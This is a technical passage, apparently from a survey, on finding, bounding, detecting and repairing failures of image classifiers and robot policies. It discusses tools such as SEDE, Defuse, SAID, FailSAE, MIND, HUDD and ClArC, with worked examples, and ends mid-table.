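Tools that group errors can help people get started, although Johnson and colleagues' results are less clear than they appear from the percentages given earlier. The study had about 45 descriptions each for Domino, PlaneSpot and random collections of errors, and only the difference between Domino and the random collections was statistically significant. The students found both tools' groups easier to describe than random errors and judged that about 13 of the 20 images in a group fitted their description, compared with 9 for random errors. PlaneSpot's groups therefore seemed as clear as Domino's but led to fewer correct conclusions.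 Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should also show images that contradict the user's theory, which would be a simple defence against confirmation bias.

Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, reports that heatmaps were enough for users to spot biases in simple cases but did little to help them understand models in complex ones. One possible reason Fel considers is that a heatmap shows which parts of an input the model relies on but not what it detects there, a gap that concept methods try to fill.

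*Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022) likewise concludes that practitioners struggle to debug models with existing explanations. The thesis also reports that the methods it tested couldn't identify mislabelled training images. InfEmbed's results on mislabelled news articles are more encouraging, though a person still had to read the articles in the group.

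Naming the concepts doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave concept bottleneck models to 12 people with expertise in skin disease and 104 lay people playing blackjack. Many participants could change the model's concept estimates and see how its answer changed. Participants agreed with the models more often, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly, and some trusted a model that was wrong.

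*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a review of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI, about half of which provided explanations. The explanations did not significantly improve the quality of decisions. The participants were using a model rather than looking for faults in it, so the result applies only indirectly to a search for faults. Still, the paper's recommendation to judge an explanation by whether it improves a specific decision makes sense here. For a search, that means measuring how many real faults engineers find, and how many false ones they report, with and without explanations.

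### A checklist

An engineer can work through these steps before acting on a finding.

1. Write the finding as a sentence that a colleague could use to pick out new images.
2. Record how many candidate groups the search considered, including the ones that looked unremarkable.
3. Measure the error rate on images that played no part in the search, some of them from a different source. Have someone who can't see the model's answers choose them.
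4. Repeat the explanations on a copy of the network with random weights. If they look much the same, change the method.
5. Train one model with a planted shortcut of the suspected kind and one without it. Check that the method finds the shortcut in the first model and raises no alarm on the second.
6. Show the group to a second person who hasn't heard the proposed description, and ask for images that contradict both descriptions.
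7. Remove the suspected feature, add it to other inputs, and make an unrelated edit of the same size for comparison.
8. Count how many of the group's errors the edit corrects.

Steps 1 to 3 are enough if the engineer only wants to send such inputs to a person for review. Retraining the model to stop using a shortcut requires the other steps too. If time is short, step 7 is the one to keep, because it tests the model's behaviour directly and doesn't depend on the explanation being right.

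## Marking out the unreliable region and flagging inputs inside it

Even a finding that passes these checks rests on a few dozen images. Suppose a network misjudges drivers whose heads are turned 55 degrees. It may also fail at 45 degrees, or it may fail at 55 only when one side of the face is in shadow. The engineer has to find where the failures begin and describe that boundary in terms that apply to new images. The system then needs a way to detect inputs that fall inside the unreliable region.

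### Searching a simulator for similar failures

*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) presents SEDE, a program that takes HUDD's clusters of photographs that a network gets wrong and turns each cluster into a rule about simulator settings. Photographs don't come with a record of head angle or lighting, so SEDE looks for simulated images, whose settings are known, that the network processes similarly.

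To decide whether a simulated image $x$ belongs to a cluster $C$, the program compares its heatmap with that of the medoid $m$, the cluster's most central image:

$$d_C(x) = \frac{\lVert H(x) - H(m) \rVert}{r_C}$$

Here $H$ is the heatmap and $r_C$ is the distance from the medoid to the farthest image in the cluster. The image belongs to the cluster if the result is at most 1. For example, if the farthest photograph is 0.10 from the medoid and a simulated image is 0.08 away, the result is 0.8, so the simulated image belongs.

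SEDE then runs three searches for each cluster. Each search keeps a set of 25 images. In each of 100 rounds, it creates new images by mixing and slightly changing the settings of existing ones, then keeps the best.

1. Find images that belong to the cluster but have settings as different from one another as possible. Otherwise the images might all happen to show blue eyes, and the rule could mention eye colour for no good reason.
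2. For each of these images, find a similar one in the cluster that the network gets wrong.
3. For each failing image, find the most similar image that the network gets right.

Fahmy and colleagues tested SEDE on two head-pose networks and one that locates facial landmarks. HUDD had found 31 clusters in the networks' errors, and SEDE produced rules for 26 of them. For four of the others, the search found no simulated image that belonged to the cluster. For the fifth, it found no simulated image that the network got wrong, possibly because the cause was jewellery, which the simulator can't draw. The searches took about 80 hours per cluster with a simulator that renders an image in 20 seconds, and 400 hours with a more detailed one that takes 100 seconds.

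If the test images come from a simulator, an engineer can usually skip these searches and learn a rule directly from the simulator's recorded settings.

### Deriving the rule

A rule learner called PART takes the settings of the failing and passing images. It builds a decision tree, turns the leaf that covers the most images into a rule, sets those images aside, and repeats this on the rest. Each image gets the prediction of the first rule that fits it. Fahmy and colleagues give an example for a head-pose network.

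| Line | Condition | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head turned more than 50.34° | Wrong |
| 2 | Head turned less than 13.34° | Right |
| 3 | Head tilted more than 60° and turned more than 30° | Wrong |
| 4 | Head tilted 60° or less | Right |
| 5 | Anything else | Wrong |

Simplified, the rule is that the network is likely to fail if the head is turned more than 50.34 degrees, or turned at least 13.34 degrees and tilted more than 60 degrees.

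The pairs of similar images help the learner place these limits. If the closest failing and passing images showed heads turned 60 and 35 degrees, the border could lie anywhere in the 25 degrees between them. A failing image at 51 degrees and a passing one at 49.5 would narrow that range to 1.5 degrees. Still, a limit of 50.34 degrees is more precise than the data can support, because each rule comes from at most 25 failing images.

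Pairing failing images with similar passing ones can hide a condition that all the failures share. If every failing image shows a driver looking up, the similar passing images probably do too, so this condition doesn't separate the two groups and the learner leaves it out. SEDE therefore adds the range of each unused setting among the failing images, such as "head raised more than 10 degrees". Some of these limits are probably accidental, since 25 images can't cover the full range of the simulators' 13 or 23 settings.

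### Testing the rule

For each rule, Fahmy and colleagues generated 500 new images with random settings inside its limits. The table compares the network's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on random simulated images and on real photographs.

| Network | Random simulated images | Inside the rules (lowest to highest) | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 87.0% | 6.2% to 79.8% | 51.7% |
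| Head pose, detailed simulator | 85.2% | 34.0% to 66.6% | 51.0% |
| Facial landmarks | 43.2% | 2.0% to 39.2% | 80.1% |

Accuracy was significantly lower inside 25 of the 26 rules, but the rules differ a lot in usefulness. The network was wrong on 93.8% of images inside the strictest head-pose rule and 20.2% inside the weakest, compared with 13.0% of random images.

The last column shows that error rates from the simulator don't carry over to real photographs. Both head-pose networks did much worse on photographs than on simulated images, and the landmark network did much better. The head-pose test photographs also all show one person. Retraining on images generated from the rules improved accuracy on photographs, which suggests that the rules apply to some extent outside the simulator. But to know the error rate inside a region, an engineer would have to photograph several people under the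 conditions that define it.

### Covering failures without excluding good inputs

Fahmy and colleagues report how often the network fails inside each rule, but not what share of all failures each rule covers. An engineer needs both numbers to decide where to put the limit, because a rule can have a very high error rate and still miss most of the failures.

In a constructed example, a network gets 180 of 1,000 photographs wrong. An engineer considers four versions of the rule "head turned beyond a given angle".

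| Limit | Images flagged | Errors among them | Error rate inside | Share of all errors covered | Share of correct answers excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 50 | 45 | 90% | 25% | 0.6% |
| 50° | 150 | 105 | 70% | 58% | 5.5% |
| 40° | 300 | 150 | 50% | 83% | 18% |
| 30° | 500 | 170 | 34% | 94% | 40% |

Lowering the limit from 50 to 40 degrees catches 45 more errors but excludes 105 more correct answers, which is worthwhile if missing an error is more than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Going from 40 to 30 catches only 20 more errors and excludes 180 more correct answers, so a missed error would have to be more than nine times as bad. A false alarm does little harm in a system that merely asks the driver to look ahead, but if every flag stops the car, a 30-degree limit would make the system unusable.

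As with the original finding, the engineer should test the chosen limit on fresh images and check how often drivers turn their heads that far in real use.

### Generating similar images

*Defuse*, a 2021 workshop paper by Slack, Kenthapadi and Rauschmayr, uses an image generator instead of a simulator. The generator compresses each training image into 10 or 15 numbers and can rebuild an image from them. Defuse changes an image's numbers slightly, rebuilds it, and keeps the new image if the classifier's answer no longer matches the original label. It then groups the kept images by their numbers.

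The original label may no longer be right, because a small change can turn one digit into another. People therefore label ten new images from each group. The group counts as a misclassification region if the classifier is wrong on more than half of them. Formally, a region consists of the images whose compressed version $q(x)$ lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a centre $z_0$, provided that

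$$\frac{\text{misclassified images in the region}}{\text{all images in the region}} > \rho$$

with $\rho = 0.5$ in these experiments.

For a classifier of handwritten digits, only 19 of 44 groups passed this check, so an engineer who skipped the labelling would have marked out many regions where the classifier was mostly right. Defuse also found six regions for a classifier of house numbers and eight for one of German traffic signs, although the researchers judged the sign groups themselves. The three classifiers scored between 93% and 99% on their ordinary test sets and between 28% and 31% inside the regions. The scores inside the regions are low partly because a group only counts if the classifier gets most of it wrong.

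Some of these images may not have a clear right answer. A very thin 6 can look like a 1. For digits, an average of 78.9% of labellers chose the most popular label for images inside the regions, compared with 87.2% for other images. For house numbers, the figures were 66.6% and 83.2%. If people disagree about an image, it makes more sense to have the system ask for a clearer picture than to count the classifier's answer as a failure.

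A program can check whether a new photograph falls in a Defuse region by compressing the photograph and measuring its distance from the region's centre. But the region has no description in words until a person writes one. Slack and colleagues measured accuracy inside the regions only on generated images, so an engineer would still have to find out how often real inputs fall inside them.

### Pairs on either side of the border

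A counterfactual can also locate the border of a failure, but only if the correct answer stays the same. Delzer and Bender's counterfactual with a bolder watermark on unsmiling faces meets this condition because the face still isn't smiling. Their other counterfactual fails it by adding a smile, which makes the classifier right to change its answer.

DeepJanus, an earlier method that Fahmy and colleagues describe, searches for such pairs deliberately. For each image in a pair, it calculates the margin $e$, the model's confidence in the right class minus its highest confidence in any other class. A positive margin means that the answer is right. The search tries to minimise

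$$F = \begin{cases} e_1 e_2 & \text{if } e_1 e_2 > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With margins of 0.3 and 0.1, both answers are right and $F$ is 0.03. If the second margin falls to −0.1, the pair lies across the border and $F$ drops to −1. DeepJanus also favours pairs whose images are close together and that differ from the pairs it has already found, so the results spread along the border. It shows the pairs as pictures, and a person has to work out what changed.

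In *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) instead start from a known point and change properties such as rotation, darkness and colour saturation in small steps until the model fails. The search program loses points for every step, so it learns to reach a failure in few steps. Because each step changes a named property, the engineer can see which change caused the failure.

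Sagar and colleagues also separate the conditions into those where the model fails, those where it works, and those the search never visited. Rules can hide the unvisited conditions. For example, the "anything else" line in the head-pose example gives a prediction for every remaining combination of settings, including untested ones. An engineer should record which combinations the search covered and treat the rest as unknown.

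### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Applying a rule in operation can be harder than deriving it. The head-pose rule requires the angle of the driver's head, but the network is supposed to estimate that angle, and its estimate is unreliable inside the region. A second camera or another sensor could supply the angle. The system could instead compute a heatmap for each new image and flag those that fall within a known cluster. This requires no settings, but it would also flag some correct answers, because SEDE's searches found that the clusters included images the networks handled correctly.

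A rule also covers only the failures someone has already found. To catch others, engineers can add a detector that examines every input. Many detectors flag unfamiliar inputs, meaning those unlike the training data, but a model can get unfamiliar inputs right and familiar ones wrong. Suppose a model classifies 900 familiar images with a 5% error rate and 100 unfamiliar images with a 40% error rate. It makes 45 errors on the familiar images and 40 on the unfamiliar ones. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss more than half of the errors, and 60 of its 100 flags would be on correct answers.

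Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, present a detector of this kind called SAID. They train a sparse autoencoder on the activations at each of several layers of an image classifier, using only familiar images, and record the average features for each class. For a new image, SAID compares the features $z_l$ at layer $l$ with the average $\mu_{\hat{c},l}$ for the class that the classifier predicts:

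$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L} \frac{z_l \cdot \mu_{\hat{c},l}}{\lVert z_l \rVert\,\lVert \mu_{\hat{c},l} \rVert}$$

Here $L$ is the set of layers, and each term is the cosine similarity, which depends on the pattern of active features, not their overall strength. If the average for "horse" is (3, 0, 1), an image with features (2, 0, 1) scores 0.99 and one with (0, 2, 1) scores 0.14. The system flags images that score below a chosen threshold.

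On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, SAID averaged an AUC of 0.924 across eight collections of unfamiliar content, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, it still accepted 26.4% of the unfamiliar ones. Its AUC was 0.986 on handwritten digits, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs, but only 0.726 on a harder collection called SSB-Hard.

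Using several layers helped on every collection. Textures and corrupted photographs stood out most in the earlier layers, and some other collections in the last layer. Karmacharya and colleagues also had a language model name the features and judge whether the active ones suited the image. It judged that they did more often for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, so the names can give a person some idea of what looked wrong.

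### Predicting wrong answers with FailSAE

FailSAE, which Ma and colleagues introduced in September 2026, predicts CLIP's errors directly. Its failure classifier is a small network that uses the 300 strongest sparse features to separate CLIP's correct answers from its errors on clean, corrupted and deliberately attacked images.

To create training data, the team ran CLIP on three photograph collections, CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). The image corruptions were speckle noise, blur, spatter and excess colour saturation. The team compared CLIP's answers with the known labels to identify its errors.

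The team trained FailSAE in three stages. They first trained the autoencoder to reconstruct CLIP's activations, then trained the failure classifier on 5% of the labelled answers while keeping the autoencoder fixed. Finally, they trained both together on another 5%, which adapted the autoencoder's features to predicting failures.

The table gives the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones. ORCA-B and ORCA-R use rules about CLIP's confidence in named concepts. SSL and SuperMentor each train a separate network on the images.

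| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA-B | 0.852 | 0.748 | 0.593 |
| ORCA-R | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.605 |
| SSL | 0.871 | 0.787 | 0.754 |
| SuperMentor | 0.917 | 0.806 | 0.776 |
| FailSAE | 0.939 | 0.856 | 0.814 |

A working system has to choose a threshold, and at a strict threshold the results are much worse than you would expect from AUCs of 0.939 on CIFAR-10 and 0.814 on ImageNet.

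Ma and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 32.0% on CIFAR-10 and 64.6% on ImageNet at a 95% true-positive rate. They don't say whether positives are errors or correct answers. The table shows what each reading would mean for 10,000 images with 2,000 errors.

| What the 95% means | Collection | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FailSAE catches 95% of errors | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 2,560 |
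| FailSAE catches 95% of errors | ImageNet | 100 | 5,168 |
| FailSAE accepts 95% of correct answers | CIFAR-10 | 640 | 400 |
| FailSAE accepts 95% of correct answers | ImageNet | 1,292 | 400 |

On ImageNet, a person would either have to review about 7,000 of the 10,000 images or miss nearly two-thirds of the errors. FailSAE could still be useful for deciding which images to review first.

These results are for the version of CLIP on which FailSAE worked best. On two other versions of CLIP and a similar model called SigLIP, the AUC ranged from 0.841 to 0.879 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.705 to 0.750 on ImageNet.

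Most of the advantage also came from training the features on failures. Without that final stage, the AUC on ImageNet was 0.702, lower than for SSL or SuperMentor, neither of which explains its predictions. A failure classifier trained directly on CLIP's activations scored even lower, at 0.646.

A flag can sometimes lead to an immediate repair. One of the attacks places a disruptive patch on part of the image. When FailSAE flags a possible attack, a program covers one area of the image at a time and checks whether the predicted chance of a correct answer rises above 85%. If it does, the program keeps that area covered and runs CLIP again. This corrected 81.2% of the failures from patch attacks on ImageNet.

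### Watching a robot's internal features

Such flags have another use in robots, because a failure often develops over several seconds. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) studied policies, the models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its method, MIND, names sparse features from a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". It keeps a name only if the concept is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active, including in attempts not used to choose the name.

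While the robot works, MIND records whether each named feature is active, how often it has been active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has switched on and off. A linear model combines these numbers into a failure score $s$, which MIND can split exactly into contributions:

$$s - \bar{s} = \sum_j w_j\,(z_j - \bar{z}_j)$$

Here $z_j$ is one of the recorded numbers, $\bar{z}_j$ is its average in successful attempts, $w_j$ is its weight, and $\bar{s}$ is the average score in successful attempts. If "bowl grasped" has a weight of −5 and is normally active in 60% of recent frames but is now active in none, it adds $-5 \times (0 - 0.6) = 3$ to the score, and MIND can report the missing grasp as a reason for the alarm.

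In simulated tasks with a policy called π0.5, MIND caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. A monitor that used all the activations, rather than only named features, caught 95% and raised false alarms in 6%. MIND's median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 for the other monitor. With two other policies, MIND did about as well as the other monitor on four of five sets of tasks and better on the fifth. Restricting the monitor to named features therefore reduced accuracy little.

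The results on a real robot arm were much weaker. The main version had an AUC of 0.70 for placing a pot and its lid on a stove and 0.60 for stacking cups, and neither was clearly better than guessing. One likely reason is that the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so the monitor had little to detect. A version combining three scores did better, catching 8 of 11 stove failures with one false alarm.

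The explanations were less reliable than the alarms. A language model turned the list of active concepts into a short diagnosis, but the diagnosis gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases for one simulated policy and 3 of 8 on the stove. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this mainly to the concept list, which doesn't cover every stage of a task.

Feature names can also mislead people who intervene on a model. In π0.5, artificially activating a feature that was normally active when the arm moved in one direction made the arm move the opposite way.

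### Comparison with plain confidence

The simplest flag uses the model's confidence, which is the highest probability it gives to any class. This requires no extra training and no explanation, so a more elaborate flag should have to outperform it. None of the three 2026 papers shows that a more elaborate flag predicts errors better than confidence does. Ma and colleagues compare FailSAE with confidence in named concepts but not with CLIP's ordinary confidence. Ahmed and colleagues compare MIND only with other monitors of internal activations and with a simple timer.

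Karmacharya and colleagues come closest, although they test for unfamiliar inputs, not errors. They include two scores based on the classifier's final output. The maximum logit is the winning class's raw score before the model converts it to a probability, and the energy score combines the raw scores of all classes. On the vision transformer, SAID's average AUC was 0.924, far above the maximum logit's 0.753 and the energy score's 0.708. On ResNet-50, an older type of network, SAID averaged 0.896, only slightly above the maximum logit's 0.872 and the energy score's 0.871. The maximum logit did better than SAID on three of the eight collections with ResNet-50, including SSB-Hard (0.725 against 0.643).

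Explanations are still likely to help with shortcuts. A classifier that recognises horses by a copyright tag may label a picture of a Ferrari with the tag as a horse, with high confidence. A confidence threshold would miss this error, but checking how much of the decision's relevance falls on the tag could catch it. An engineer who has confirmed such a shortcut can build this check without training a general failure detector. For failures with no known cause, it makes sense to test plain confidence first and add an explanation-based detector only if it catches errors that confidence misses.

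### Failures that were absent from training

A failure detector trained on examples of failure may detect only the kinds it was trained on. FailSAE's test images came from separate photographs, but the team used a similar process to create the training and test images, so the results don't show whether FailSAE would detect errors caused by something else, such as fog or an unusual camera angle. An engineer could test this by leaving blur out of the training data and testing on blurred images, then repeating the process for each other corruption and attack.

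SAID has an advantage here because it never trains on unfamiliar images, so every collection in its test was new to it. For the same reason, it can't learn which unfamiliar images the model handles well.

Ahmed and colleagues' cup-stacking experiment shows how a learned monitor can miss a new situation completely. The best version of MIND caught every attempt that failed on the second cup and none that failed on the first. The first-cup failures ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned to check.

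## Retraining the model and moving its decision boundary

A detector can keep some of a model's mistakes from doing harm, but it doesn't stop the model from making them. To correct them, engineers usually have to retrain the model, which moves its decision boundary. How they should retrain it depends on why it fails on a particular group of inputs.

### Matching the repair to the cause

| Cause of the failure | Repair | What can go wrong |
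|---|---|---|
| Too few training examples of one kind | Collect and label more of them | The new images all come from one source and bring a shortcut with them |
| Wrong labels | Correct them and retrain | Engineers check only the labels the model disagrees with, so the data drift towards the model's opinion |
| No class for the right answer | Add the class and label examples of it | Old images of the new class keep their old labels |
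| A shortcut | Break its link with the answer in the data, or make the model less sensitive to it | The feature also contains real evidence |
| Inputs that are too poor, or outside the intended use | Improve the sensor, or have a person decide | The fallback is slow, or people ignore it |

Correcting labels should come first, because every other repair that involves training depends on them. Sometimes faulty examples can be deleted, like the mismatched prompts and answers behind the Russian replies. Deletion works less well for shortcuts because, as Anders and colleagues point out, an image that contains the shortcut usually contains valid evidence too. Deleting the tagged horse pictures would remove a fifth of the horse pictures, and if 98% of a class has the shortcut, deletion would leave only 2% of it.

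### How HUDD chooses new images

When errors come from a shortage of training examples, most new images help little. The gaze network already gets 96% of them right, so an engineer who labels 100 at random will find about four errors. HUDD uses its clusters of errors to pick images that are more likely to help.

The engineers first collect a large pool of unlabelled images, 72,500 for the gaze network. The program computes a heatmap for each and measures its distance to the nearest error in every cluster. Distance alone can't settle which images to label, because even an image the network handles well is closer to one cluster than to the others. Fahmy and colleagues therefore give each cluster a quota:

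$$U_j = (N \times s)\,(1 - A)\,\frac{|C_j|}{|C|}$$

Here $N$ is the number of test images, $A$ is the accuracy on them, $|C_j|$ is the number of errors in cluster $j$, and $|C|$ is the number of errors in all clusters. The selection factor $s$ depends on how much labelling the engineers can do, and the team set it to 0.3.

$N(1-A)$ is the number of test errors, so the total is 30% of the errors. For the gaze network, this gives $0.3 \times 5{,}371 \approx 1{,}611$ images. The paper reports 1,615, and the difference may come from rounding within clusters. A cluster with 100 errors gets $1{,}611 \times 100 / 5{,}371 \approx 30$ images.

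The program assigns each image to its nearest cluster, starting with the images that are closest to a cluster. If that cluster has filled its quota, the image can go to the next nearest. The quotas cap the number of images in each cluster, which limits the damage from a cluster whose members have nothing in common.

The formula assumes that the new images contain the same mix of failures as the test set. That is reasonable if both come from the same cameras and roads, but doubtful if the engineers collected the new images in another season. The quotas also depend on how common each failure is, so a rare but dangerous failure gets few images.

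Once the engineers have labelled the chosen images, HUDD duplicates some at random until every cluster has as many as the largest. This turned the gaze network's 1,615 images into 4,192, or 262 for each of 16 clusters. HUDD then continues training the existing network on these images and the original training set. Keeping the original images helps prevent the network from getting worse at what it already does well.

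### What the clusters add

Fahmy and colleagues compared HUDD with two simpler procedures that required the same amount of labelling. Both picked images at random from the same pool. One retrained the network on all of these images, and the other used only those the network got wrong. Both duplicated images until they had as many as HUDD. The team ran every procedure ten times.

| What the network recognises | Accuracy before | After HUDD | After the better random procedure | HUDD's lead in points |
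|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% | 0.43 |
| Open or closed eyes | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% | 2.08 |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% | 1.40 |
| Positions of facial landmarks | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% | 1.40 |
| Whether a person wears glasses | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% | 0.37 |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% | 0.30 |

HUDD's gains range from 0.28 to 30.24 points, but it beats the better random procedure by only 0.30 to 2.08 points. For facial landmarks, 28.8 of the 30.2 points did not depend on the clusters. That network had been trained on six simulated faces, and the new pool added two more, which would probably have helped however the engineers chose the images.

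A small lead in accuracy can still matter, because it can mean many fewer errors. For open and closed eyes, the error rate after retraining was 5.6% with HUDD and 7.7% with random images, so selecting images from HUDD's clusters left about a quarter fewer errors than selecting them at random. On the gaze network, both random procedures slightly reduced accuracy.

However, the team measured these results on the same test images that had supplied the clusters. HUDD selected new training images for their resemblance to the errors in that set, and the random procedures did not, so its lead might shrink on fresh test images. On this evidence, the clusters are mainly useful for helping engineers understand the failures. Using them to choose training images brings a modest extra benefit, and only where labelling is expensive. A simulator labels its images for free, so an engineer could train on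 the whole pool.

### How a shortcut tilts the boundary

The Squares dataset shows what has to change when the cause is a shortcut. Let $f$ be the brightness of the small square and $b$ the brightness of the background, both between 0 and 1. The correct answer is "bright" if $f$ is at least 0.5. If $f$ is on the horizontal axis and $b$ is on the vertical axis, the ideal boundary is the vertical line $f = 0.5$.

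As a simplified example, suppose bright squares usually appear on bright backgrounds, and a model answers "bright" whenever

$$0.1f + 0.9b - 0.5 > 0$$

The model's boundary is nearly horizontal, falling from $b = 0.56$ at the left edge of the chart to $b = 0.44$ at the right. A dark square ($f = 0.2$) on a bright background ($b = 0.9$) scores 0.33, so the model wrongly calls the square bright. If retraining swaps the two weights, the boundary becomes nearly vertical, the same image scores −0.23, and the model correctly calls the square dark.

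Delzer and Bender plotted the boundary of a real network by generating images across the whole chart. They had trained it on the symmetric version of Squares, in which the background alone gives the right answer for 784 of the 800 training images. The boundary was nearly horizontal. The network scored 97.5% on the validation images, which had the same shortcut.

The model's average group accuracy on a balanced test set was only 51.1%. This is the mean of its accuracies on four groups, one for each combination of square and background. A model that uses only the background gets two groups right and two wrong, which gives 50%. The worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four, was 1.8%.

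The network had classified every training image correctly, including the eight in each of the two rare groups. It had fitted those sixteen images individually without learning the rule they illustrate.

### Retraining only the last layer

The quickest repair is meant for a network that has already learned the right feature but gives it too little weight. In the simplified example, the model computes both $f$ and $b$, so only the weights 0.1 and 0.9 have to change. Deep feature reweighting, a method from 2023, makes this kind of change in three steps.

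1. Sort labelled images into groups by class and shortcut.
2. Take the same number from each group, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the answer.
3. Freeze the rest of the network and retrain its last layer on this balanced set.

The smallest group limits the size of the set, so with eight images in each rare group, Delzer and Bender could use only 32 in total. In most cases, the network already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero and training could correct very little. On Squares, the boundary hardly moved. The follicle data had enough images to use 93 per group. The network initially classified only 81.6% of these images correctly, and the average group accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.7%.

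The method's developers recommend setting the balanced images aside before the first training run. Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method had the same data, which probably made this method look weaker than it is.

### Removing a concept direction

If the shortcut corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, a program can remove it there. Anders and colleagues call their family of methods for this Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC. The engineer computes a concept activation vector for the shortcut and scales it to length 1. The program then inserts an extra step after the chosen layer:

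$$h(a) = a - \bigl(v \cdot a - v \cdot z\bigr)\,v$$

Here $a$ is the activations, $v$ is the vector and $z$ is the average activation of images without the shortcut. The step sets the amount of the shortcut in every image to the average for images without it, and leaves all other directions unchanged.

In the earlier watermark example, images without the mark had average activations of (1, 1) and the vector pointed along the first neuron, so $v$ is (1, 0). An image with activations (4.2, 0.7) becomes (1, 0.7), which removes the information the later layers could use to detect a watermark.

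This version, projective ClArC, can work without retraining, although Delzer and Bender retrained the later layers for up to 25 passes through the data. Another version adds the shortcut to images of other classes and retrains the later layers, so that the shortcut no longer predicts any one class. Anders and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits after colouring a fifth of the examples of one digit. The networks scored about 99% on an ordinary test set, but some fell to 10% when every digit had that colour. After the repair, they did almost as well on coloured digits as on ordinary ones.

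The results on photographs were mixed. Adding a puzzle-piece pattern to every image made an unrepaired network's accuracy collapse, while the repaired network's accuracy recovered to about 50%. The repair made little difference for a small watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, mainly because the watermark hardly affected the network before the repair.

The vector can also capture features other than the shortcut. Anders and colleagues wanted to remove the influence of rounded corners in some pictures of stoles, a kind of long scarf. But all those pictures also showed the same person in the same blue stole. When the team applied the correction at a deep layer, the heatmaps showed less relevance on the stole and more on the corners. The examples need to vary in everything except the shortcut, which is difficult when there are only a few.

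Even a good vector removes some real evidence if the network represents that evidence in partly the same direction. The step also applies to every class, so removing snow because it may be a shortcut for "wolf" also removes valid evidence for "ski slope".

### Penalties on wrong reasons

An engineer can instead keep the network's structure and change the training loss. A 2017 method called Right for the Right Reasons adds a penalty when an explanation gives high relevance to parts of an image that someone has marked as irrelevant. This works for a tag in the corner of an image but not for a colour cast, because the cast covers the same pixels as the evidence the model should use.

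A newer version, Right Reason ClArC, penalises a direction inside the network:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\bigl(\nabla_a[m \cdot f(a)] \cdot v\bigr)^2$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second penalizes the square of the network's sensitivity to the shortcut, with weight $\lambda$. The list $m$ has one number for each class, and setting a class's number to 0 switches the penalty off for that class, which solves the problem with snow. In the earlier example, the sensitivity of "horse" to the watermark was 0.6, which gives a penalty of $0.36\lambda$. Halving the sensitivity cuts the penalty to $0.09\lambda$.

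Training adjusts the weights to lower this penalty while keeping the model's answers right. If $\lambda$ is too small, the model keeps using the shortcut, and if it is too large, the model becomes less accurate. Delzer and Bender tried values from 0.1 to 10 million and found that small changes in the settings could drastically alter the result.

Anders and colleagues have a more basic objection to penalties on explanations. An engineer can manipulate a model's explanations without changing its answers, so a lower penalty doesn't prove that the model has stopped using the feature. The gradient in the newer version also covers only tiny changes. After either repair, the engineer should still add the whole watermark to some images and see whether the answers change.

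### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Counterfactual knowledge distillation creates the training images that the data lack. It uses the network's own mistakes to decide which images to make.

1. For each image, a generator produces counterfactuals, realistic versions on which the network changes its answer.
2. An expert looks at each one and decides whether the right answer has really changed.
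3. If it has, the program discards the image. If it hasn't, the counterfactual is misleading, and it joins the training data with the original label.
4. The program retrains the network on the enlarged set, and the process can start again.

Suppose the generator makes the watermark on an unsmiling face bolder, and the network then classifies the face as "smiling". The expert labels the new picture "not smiling". Unsmiling faces with bold watermarks were rare in the training data, so each such picture weakens the link between watermark and smile. Counterfactuals that add a real smile mostly fall into groups that are already large, so the program discards them.

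Feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals on which the expert agrees with the network, measures the repair's progress. If the expert agrees on 1,000 out of 4,000, feedback accuracy is 25%, and it should rise towards 100% as the network stops relying on the shortcut. Nobody has to sort the images into groups, or even name the shortcut in advance. According to Delzer and Bender, earlier work found that the method helps even when the rare groups contain no images. The other repairs described here need at least some examples without the usual link.

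On the symmetric version of Squares, one round of distillation raised average group accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5% and worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 88.3%. The decision boundary became almost vertical and was smoother than after any other repair.

In this experiment, the researchers used an oracle model in place of a human expert. They had trained this network on a balanced version of the data, in which the shortcut didn't predict the answer. A human expert would have had to judge four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images, and experts get tired and disagree, especially about microscope images. The oracle also gave distillation some indirect help, because it had learned from balanced data that the other methods never received.

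### Results of the 2026 comparison

Delzer and Bender applied each repair to the same biased networks. They also included group distributionally robust optimisation, which retrains all the layers and gives more weight to groups with a high loss. The table shows average group accuracy on the test images, in per cent. "Projection" means projective ClArC and "penalty" means Right Reason ClArC.

| Dataset | Before | Distillation | Penalty | Projection | Group weighting | Last layer |
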